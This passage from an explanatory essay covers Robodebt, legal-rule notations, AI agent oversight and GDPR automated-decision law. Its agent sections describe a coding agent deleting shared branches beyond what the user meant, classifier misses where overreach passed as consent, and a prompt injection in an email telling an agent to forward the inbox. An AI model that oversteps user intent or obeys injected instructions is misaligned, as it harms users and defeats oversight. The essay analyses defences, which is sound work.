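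The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over and falsely claimed that Human Services had since adjusted its plan. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services further draft advice, which officials neither had finalised nor acted on. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, had advised that aspects of the practice were unlawful.

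The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the conflicting legal advice. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had tried to conceal the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman.

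The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading officials at Social Services and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

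Officials and ministers therefore knew, or could have found out, what a designer might ask about the rule: how it worked, how often it disagreed with manual calculations and why lawyers doubted it. They were unwilling to act on this information or to pass it on to people who might have stopped the scheme.

### Compensation and reform

The government expected Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

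The first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, on top of the government's refunds and cancelled debts. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to an appeal and a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on June 23, 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The catchwords in Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence". They also list misfeasance in public office, a claim the settlement does not prove. This civil wrong can cover officials who know, or recklessly disregard, that they are acting unlawfully.

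Legal reform has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review, a body to audit the systems, and business rules and algorithms open to examination by independent experts. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put the recommendations on automation into law, but the government is reportedly unlikely to support it (Kate Chaney, 2026).

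A narrower duty starts on December 10, 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that this can include software that only recommends a decision to a person. Welfare recipients would learn that a program was involved, but a general description could still leave out a detail such as dividing yearly income by 26.

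The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), new guidance for government lawyers on drafting laws, states that a computer system needs express authority in legislation to make decisions, and that the law must name a person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or agency head. The law then treats the computer's decisions as that person's own. This is a fiction, since no minister could examine 433,000 debts. Naming such a person is still more sensible than putting a junior official's name on each letter, as Cigna did with its doctors, because a minister or agency head can have the rule changed.

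### A table with a row for missing income

A designer could have written the benefit rule in a form that made averaging much easier to spot. Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for doing this, which the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, first published in 2015. The designer draws a box for each sub-decision and arrows from the information it depends on. The diagram can also link a box to its authority, such as a section of an Act. For the invented benefit, three boxes are enough:

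| Sub-decision | Arrows lead in from |
|---|---|
| Income this fortnight | Payslips or bank records |
| Benefit due | Income this fortnight, full benefit rate |
| Overpayment | Benefit due, benefit already paid |

No arrow runs from the yearly tax total to the first box, because the total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A designer who wanted to average the total across fortnights would have to add that arrow, and a lawyer could then ask which section of the law allowed it.

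Behind each box is a table of rules. This one settles the benefit due:

| Row | Income recorded for this fortnight? | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A$100 or less | A$500 |
| 2 | Yes | More than A$100 but less than A$1,100 | 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100) |
| 3 | Yes | A$1,100 or more | A$0 |
| 4 | No | Any | Send to a caseworker and raise no debt |

Payslips and bank records would show that the woman in the example earned nothing in each fortnight she didn't work. Row 1 would then apply, so she was due A$500 and has no debt. If her records were missing, under row 4 the case would go to a caseworker, who could phone the employer or ask whether her hours were regular. The department would have to establish the debt instead of leaving her to disprove it.

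The table also lists a missing record separately from an income of zero. Confusing the two is similar to the error that caused Allegheny County's faulty risk scores. If a table has no row for missing data, the programmer might fill the gap with zero, an average or another convenient value.

DMN lets a designer specify that only one row may apply to any case. Software can check the table for overlaps, where two rows apply, and for gaps, where none does. If someone changed the result in row 4 to "use yearly income divided by 26", the table would still pass both checks. They test only whether the rules are complete and consistent, so someone who knows the law has to check whether the rules are lawful.

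Row 4 costs money. Human Services had about 860,000 mismatches. If each took a caseworker five hours (an assumed figure), the work would take 4.3 million hours, or about 2,700 people for a year at 1,600 hours each. At an assumed A$100,000 per person, that comes to about A$270 million. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be less than the A$971 million that the government spent on Robodebt. Like Robodebt's actual savings, the savings from row 4 would have been far below the A$4.77 billion the government had promised.

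### Writing the law and the code together

In DMN, the link to the law can be just a section number beside a box. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, ties the code more closely to the law. Its users copy the text of a statute into a file and write the code for each passage beneath it. A lawyer and a programmer can then work through the law together, one passage at a time.

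Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), who introduced the language in *Catala*, designed it around the way statutes state a general rule and then add exceptions, often many pages later. Ordinary programming languages make the programmer merge these into one long chain of conditions, which soon stops resembling the law. In Catala, each exception stays with the passage that creates it. The invented benefit might look like this, with the code simplified:

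| Text of the law | Code beneath it |
|---|---|
| The benefit is A$500 a fortnight. | benefit = 500 |
| If income in the fortnight exceeds A$100, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that amount, but not below zero. | exception, if income > 100: benefit = the larger of 0 and 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100) |

If two exceptions apply to the same person and nobody has specified which takes priority, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one. The lawyer then has to find out what the legislature intended, and may find that the law does not settle it.

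Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on a section of American tax law about profits from selling a home, and on French family benefits, where they found a bug in the state's official implementation. They also proved mathematically that the main steps in translating Catala into runnable code preserve its meaning. The proof protects against errors in those steps, but not against a lawyer misreading the statute.

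Later work applied Catala to French housing benefits. In *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023), Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani used that work to examine choices that programmers make without anyone noticing when they turn legal rules into software. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2025) built *CUTECat*, a tool that invents people whose circumstances trigger each rule in a Catala program. It generated hundreds of thousands of test cases, including some for the housing benefit. Someone still has to decide whether the program's answer to each one is right, and no legal team could check them all by hand. It would be sensible for lawyers to check one example for each rule and exception, including a person who works for half the year.

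Catala might have exposed a central mistake in Robodebt. Two officials at Human Services believed that section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act allowed them to average income. The section allows a form of averaging, but only in the circumstances it specifies. In a Catala file, the code for averaging would have appeared beneath that text as an exception, and a careful reader could have seen that the code lacked the conditions.

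The officials might also have written their misreading into the file without noticing the mistake. The code would have run without errors and applied the unlawful rule. The people likely to object were the lawyers at Social Services, who had already done so in ordinary prose.

### Whether a written rule gives people control

Written specifications make choices easier to inspect, as their supporters say. A caseworker who averages someone's income from habit may leave no trace of the choice, but anyone can read a rule written in row 4 of a table. A written rule also treats people with the same facts alike, and a correction to it applies to every later case. This consistency probably also made Robodebt easier to undo, because the government could cancel every debt based on averaging without first judging each person's honesty.

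Applying the averaging rule consistently multiplied the harm. If caseworkers had handled the mismatches separately, some would have averaged the income and others would have phoned the employer, and complaints about the first group might have alerted managers to the difference. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the automation as "extremely rigid", because the rules stayed in place until a person changed them. A mistake in a written rule affects every case the rule covers, whether the rule governs benefits or limits what an AI agent may do.

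It also matters who can read the rule. The officials running Robodebt already knew that it relied on averaging, but Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the people receiving the letters needed a diagram to learn this. A published table would have made it much harder to claim that nothing had changed, provided an auditor could confirm that the department's software used it. The Royal Commission was right to recommend opening business rules to outside experts, because people outside the department can make it politically damaging for a minister to ignore them, even though they cannot switch a scheme off.

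Some of the most important choices are about whom a rule leaves out. Human Services marked the files of vulnerable people so that staff could offer them extra help, but it decided that the marks for released prisoners and people with heavy caring responsibilities were not relevant to these reviews. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended documenting such exclusions clearly and, where possible, building them into the technical specification. A welfare organisation could then see that carers were missing from the list and argue for adding them.

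Other parts of the law are hard to handle this way. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives "whether a person has made reasonable efforts" as an example of a question that calls for judgement, and warns against systems that apply fixed criteria where officials should consider the merits of each case. Suppose a law excused people who had made reasonable efforts to find old payslips, and a programmer defined this as sending two emails to the former employer. The system would then pass someone who sent both emails to an address she knew was dead, but fail someone who visited the employer's closed shop and tracked down its former manager.

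When a rule leaves "reasonable" undefined, two caseworkers may treat the same person differently. A table covering the clear cases could reduce the disagreement, for instance by excusing anyone whose employer no longer exists. The remaining cases would go to a caseworker with a list of what the person had tried, and the caseworker would still have to decide whether those efforts were enough.

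## AI agents: approval prompts, written limits and signed authorisations

An expert could have found Robodebt's mistake by reading its rule, because the system did only what its programmers had written. AI agents choose their steps as they work, so nobody can read those steps in advance. Developers have tried asking a person to approve each risky step, limiting which steps an agent may take, and having users sign an authorisation that other parties can check.

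### One coding task

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a developer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Some branches exist only on the developer's laptop, and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the branches on the laptop.

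The language model can only request an action, such as deleting a file. The program around it checks the request against permission rules, which can allow it, block it or refer it to the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before every file change and command. In auto mode, which the company introduced in March 2026, a second model called a classifier replaces most of these prompts.

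| Action the agent proposes | With approval prompts | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the team's notes | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks the developer | Runs, since she can review the change later |
| List the branches on the server | Asks the developer | The classifier checks it and should allow it |
| Delete branches on the server | Asks the developer | The classifier blocks it, and the agent finds another way or asks |

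With approval prompts, the developer could stop the deletion if she understood what she was approving. But most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In the 290 reports of agents damaging files that the paper analysed, weak user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 reports, and the prompt had not made the effect of the command clear in 31.

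### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or set Claude Code to run commands without prompting. Nearly half of the command-line version's users have written standing rules that allow certain commands. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which can do almost anything.

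A better test of attention is to show people a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study through a research company. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

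| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone would have let through 116 dangerous commands. Requiring the tester to approve each command as well would have reduced that to 110, so human review would have added very little protection.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this study. Still, the gap is very large. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because they missed about five out of six even at the start.

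Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

### What replaced the prompt

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other apps on those plans.

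The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It first runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any command the check flags. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

In tests before the launch, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a developer who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's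 history.

The developer knows what she meant, which gives her an advantage over the classifier. She may not be able to decode a long command, but she can easily say whether she wanted to delete branches her colleagues use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Amazon has also argued against relying on repeated approvals. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) recounts an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gave to The Register. Brandwine said people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after many false ones. He has made a similar argument about shortcuts in organisations since at least 2017, according to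 The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted. If the agent causes an outage, Eric is still responsible. Amazon combines this with automated checks and narrow permissions. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers dropped slow human checks, but Anthropic's study of testers supports Brandwine on the decline in attention.

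Separate identities make it easier to trace what happened, but they don't show who could have prevented it. It seems fair to hold an employee responsible if she chose the task and set the agent's limits. If her employer chose the limits and expects her to leave the agent running overnight, she could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for something she had little control over.

### Limits outside the model

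The simplest limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can work without touching anything outside. Inside it, the program can approve commands automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports, citing Anthropic, that this cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. But many tasks need access to the internet or a shared server, and each opening in the sandbox takes work to configure and weakens the isolation. The agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox.

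A list of permitted actions gives finer control. It might let the agent run the project's tests but not install software. For more complicated limits, the user can write a specification, which a separate program checks before each action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the branches could look like this in plain pseudocode:

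```
rule protect_shared_branches
  when  the agent is about to delete a branch
  if    the branch is on the shared server
  then  ask the user
```

Suppose the agent proposes two deletions:

- "typo-fix", on the laptop: the rule is triggered, but the condition is false, so the deletion goes ahead.
- "payments-v2", on the server: the condition is true, so the program pauses and asks the developer.

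The checking program gives the same answer however persuasive the agent's reasons are. But the rule covers only deletion. If the agent overwrote "payments-v2" with an empty version, the team's work could disappear without triggering the rule.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses the default, so the program blocks any action that no rule allows. Overwriting the branch would then fail unless a rule allowed it. Progent is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

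In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first set of rules, which allow the agent only to find that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes wider permissions. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt.

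The model that updates the rules could also fall for the hidden instruction. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of actions that rules P allow. An update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In words, the new rules must not allow anything that the old ones blocked. Any wider permission needs approval.

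### What the rules achieved and cost

| | AgentSpec | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| If no rule covers an action | It goes ahead | The program blocks it |
| Main results | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous task for a robot agent | Cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in one test and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another |
| Effect on ordinary tasks | The robot agent completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6% | Little change |
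| Other costs | A few milliseconds per check, and someone has to write the rules | 6% of rule updates in one test needed approval |

Wang and colleagues wrote their main rules by hand from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so their results show that the method works well when someone has already described the danger. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, those rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some rules failed because the model had listed only the sensitive files in its examples and left out similar ones. Another rule, meant to prevent unsafe pouring, banned the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.

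Shi and colleagues ran their main tests as if the user approved every request for wider permissions. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed each request, but the researchers assumed that this person was security-conscious and would reject any malicious address. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven, so the results with automatic approval are a better guide to what ordinary users can expect. Those results are still good, because the system depends much less on the user's attention.

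The need for such protection may also be shrinking. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, only 0.09% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, the attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks prepared against the latest models might succeed more often.

Strict rules can make an agent much less useful. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all 735 injected instructions with the rules in force and 425 without them. But the rules cut the number of tasks it completed by about a third, from 523 to 351. *ActGov* (2026) tested rules on tasks they were not written for. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks, compared with 60% under suitable rules and 77% with none. A company whose agents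 do many kinds of work would have to keep writing new rules or accept a lot of failed tasks.

Writing the rules takes time. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that its researchers had to write rules by hand for three more agents before they could test Progent on a wider range of tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. A solver can prove that new rules are no more permissive than the old ones, but not that the old ones were safe.

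### Ordinary code that asks one question at a time

Some tasks don't need an agent to choose the steps at all. A programmer can write the process as ordinary code and use a language model only for the judgements that are hard to express as rules. The branch clean-up could work like this:

1. The code lists the branches on the laptop. It keeps those that nobody has changed for 90 days and whose work is already in the main program.
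2. For each one, it gives the model the branch's notes and asks, "Do these notes suggest that someone still needs this branch?" The model must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".
3. The code records the question, the answer, the time and the version of the model.
4. It deletes the branch if the answer is "no" and otherwise adds it to a list for the developer.

This reverses the arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues analysed. The program calls the model as an outside source, and the program's code determines what happens with the answer. The model can't act on the server because no step in the code lets it. An answer of "unsure" goes to a person, just as a Decision Model and Notation table can have a separate row for missing data.

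An attacker could still write misleading notes to make the model answer "no", but at worst the team would lose an old branch whose work survives elsewhere. Suppose 200 branches pass the first step, people still need 20 of them, and the model wrongly answers "no" for 5% of those 20. The team would lose one branch and could find the wrong answer in the log.

If the program also prompts the model for a reason, the developer should treat that reason with caution, since it may not reflect what produced the answer. The design also fails when something unexpected happens, such as a change in how the server labels branches. An agent might work around the change, while the ordinary program would stop or make the same mistake on every branch. That limitation is usually acceptable for a routine task with known steps. The design would not suit finding the cause of an unfamiliar bug, because nobody knows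 the steps beforehand.

### Signing for a purchase

When an agent buys something, the shop and the bank also need to know that the user authorised it. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the example of an agent that buys a jacket in a particular colour if the price falls below a set amount.

AP2's current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. The user consents on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model.

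| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | The final basket and payment | Limits on the basket and payment, for use by one named agent |
| The agent signs | Nothing | The final basket and payment |
| The shop checks | That the user approved the basket it offered | That the basket also fits the limits |
| The payment provider checks | That the user approved the payment | That the payment also fits the limits |

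For the jacket, the user might authorise her agent to buy "one green waterproof jacket, size M, up to £80" while she is absent. The authorisation contains a cryptographic key belonging to her agent, so another agent can't use the authorisation. AP2 recommends making it expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a jacket, it signs the purchase with its key and sends the signed purchase with the authorisation. The shop and the payment provider must check both documents with ordinary code, even if they use language models elsewhere. If the price is £85, the check fails. The agent is not allowed to try another purchase under the same authorisation until it receives a rejection, which prevents it from buying several jackets at once.

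The documents also contain a hash of the shop's offer, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the offer changes the code. In a dispute, investigators can recalculate the code and compare the mandates with the receipts from the shop and the payment processor. If everything matches, they have strong evidence of what the user authorised and what the agent bought.

Suppose the agent buys a green, waterproof jacket in size M for £75, and it turns out to be second-hand and non-returnable. The record would show that the purchase fitted the limits, but not whether the user read them before signing or realised that they allowed used clothing. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should turn the user's request into limits, which is the step where a misunderstanding is most likely. It also doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how long to keep the records. A court or card company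 would still have to decide who pays for the jacket.

Few businesses seem to rely on the protocol so far. As of July 28, 2026, the website-analysis company Lumar had found early pilots but no verified live use by an outside company. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in, and released version 0.2, which supports purchases while the user is absent. Two of the alliance's working groups continue to develop the protocol, according to AP2's website.

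Other standards may also replace it. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing its own way for card companies to see what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

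A person can give informed approval only if she understands the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents erode this ability.

They first argue that the user wants to finish her own task but must also check an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does most of the work, she also gets out of practice and loses track of the project, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

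Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that industrial plants did not have. If developers train future models on users' approvals, a tired user's click counts as a sign of good work. Training could then favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans because they are easy to approve, and these would make users even less careful.

The paper proposes six groups of remedies. Applied to the branch clean-up, they might look like this:

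| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The developer writes down which branches she expects to delete before seeing the agent's list |
| Decision design | The agent presents all the deletions together for one decision |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The company occasionally adds a wrong deletion to see whether she catches it |
| Training and exercises | She sometimes does the clean-up without the agent |
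| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks and shares the reviewing with a colleague |
| Role design | Someone who doesn't benefit from finishing quickly approves the deletions |

Anthropic's tests give good support for the claim that people become less careful within a session. There is less evidence that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill, and most of it comes from other kinds of automation and from uses of AI such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility but have not observed it.

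They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but note that users seldom study explanations closely and may trust the software more because of them. A third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that a user's approval is a poor measure of how carefully the user checked.

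Planted errors are probably the most useful of their proposals, because they measure whether a reviewer catches mistakes and not just how often she clicks "approve". They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, reviewers may start looking for the kinds of error that get planted and pay less attention to other kinds.

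### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Anthropic and Amazon want to remove most routine approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. A developer who sees fewer actions has fewer chances to learn from them, but she learns little by approving code she hasn't read. Doing some of the work by hand would maintain her skills better than answering prompts.

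Reducing the number of prompts is not enough, though. An 84% reduction would cut a session of 100 prompts to 16, well below the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. But those testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If the remaining prompts still show raw commands, users may approve most of the dangerous ones.

People seem to engage more with an agent's plans than with its individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of the requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Experienced users enable automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).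 This suggests that some people monitor the agent without approving every step.

After a person approves a plan, the agent may still depart from it or make an important choice while carrying it out. In the trial with data analysts, a single line of code could determine how the farms were weighted. A separate program can hold the agent to the limits in an approved plan, but it cannot detect an important choice that the plan left open. The agent would have to state such choices in the plan or stop when it reached one.

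The developer could approve a plan to delete only the old branches on her laptop whose work is already in the main program, and the checking program would enforce those limits. The agent would have to ask before deleting anything on the server, and the prompt could read, "Delete 14 branches from the shared server? Three contain work that exists nowhere else." She could answer that without decoding a command. If the checking program also kept a copy of every deleted branch for 30 days, she could recover from a mistake that she had not foreseen and the limits did not prevent.

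## European and British law: when a decision counts as human

Unlike a developer who uses a coding agent, someone who applies for a loan, a job or a benefit cannot choose how closely to check the work of the software that assesses them. European and British law therefore gives applicants rights against the organisations involved. Some of these rights apply only to automated decisions, so courts and regulators have to settle how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human.

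### The right in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, sets out three conditions:

1. There is a decision.
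2. It rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, finances or performance at work.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when one of these exceptions applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The two examples of automated decisions in the GDPR's introductory text are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

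The word "solely" suggests two ways around the rule. An organisation could have an employee approve whatever the software produces, or one firm could run the software and leave the formal decision to another. The SCHUFA case concerned the second arrangement.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau. It predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics, and sells the resulting scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about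 contracts.

If the court had accepted that argument, OQ could have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

| | If only the lender had made a decision | Under the court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Has no duty to explain, because it decided nothing | Must comply with Article 22 and explain the score |
| The lender | May have a duty to explain, but doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score | Keeps any duty that its own decision creates |

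The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA had plainly carried out profiling. The score also affected people significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit bureau as well as the lender.

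A bank employee's review matters under this ruling only if it affects who gets a loan. If she examines each applicant's income and often lends to people with low scores, the score doesn't determine the outcome, so SCHUFA has probably not made a decision in the legal sense. If she just signs a refusal whenever the score is low, Article 22 still covers the score.

The court did not say how to measure whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The refusal rate alone can mislead, because a bank, like the judge in Dane County, might have made many of the same decisions without the score. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off would be more informative. If their incomes and debts are nearly the same, but the bank lends to 90% of those above and 4% of those below, the score is determining who gets a loan.

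The ruling does not ban credit scoring. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts that it did, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### An explanation the customer can use

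People subject to automated decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU ruled on what this phrase means in a dispute over an Austrian phone contract costing €10 a month. The legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good.

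The ruling, as summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

For example, the company might write: "You scored 570 and needed 600. If you had lived at your address for three years instead of four months, you would have scored 615." If she has actually lived there for six years, she could point that out. If four months is correct, she could argue that it is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month. A formula with 60 weights would be more complete but much less useful to her.

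Such an explanation can also mislead if the company chooses which change to mention. The score might depend even more on her postcode, a reason she would probably find harder to accept. The wider duty to describe which data the company used, and how, is therefore an important addition to the single example.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide for themselves what to withhold. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The GDPR does not allow a national law that generally excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

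### The job applicants nobody considered

Hiring software can reject people automatically even when a manager chooses who gets the job. Suppose 200 people apply for a post at a town hall. A supplier's program ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, and a manager interviews five people and hires one. Of the 199 rejections, 180 result from the ranking and the cut-off, without anyone having read the application.

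Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, offer a way to analyse such a process, which they applied to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to use. They map where information enters a process, how people and programs transform it, and who can see the result. A process is transparent to someone to the degree that it can settle the questions they have a legitimate reason to ask. For the town hall, those questions might include:

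| Person asking | Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate whom the manager interviewed | Why did you hire her and not me? | The manager's reasons |
| The candidate ranked 140th | Why did nobody read my application? | The reasons for the ranking and for stopping at 20 |
| An auditor | Did the process treat all the candidates equally? | Records for all 200 candidates |

The manager can answer the first question but not the second. The supplier may know why the program ranked someone 140th, but only the town hall knows why the recruiter stopped at 20. The candidate needs both explanations, just as OQ needed information that her lender did not have. If nobody kept the rankings, the answer no longer exists, and even a well-written explanation would be guesswork. Brännström and colleagues set aside whether the candidate would understand a true answer.

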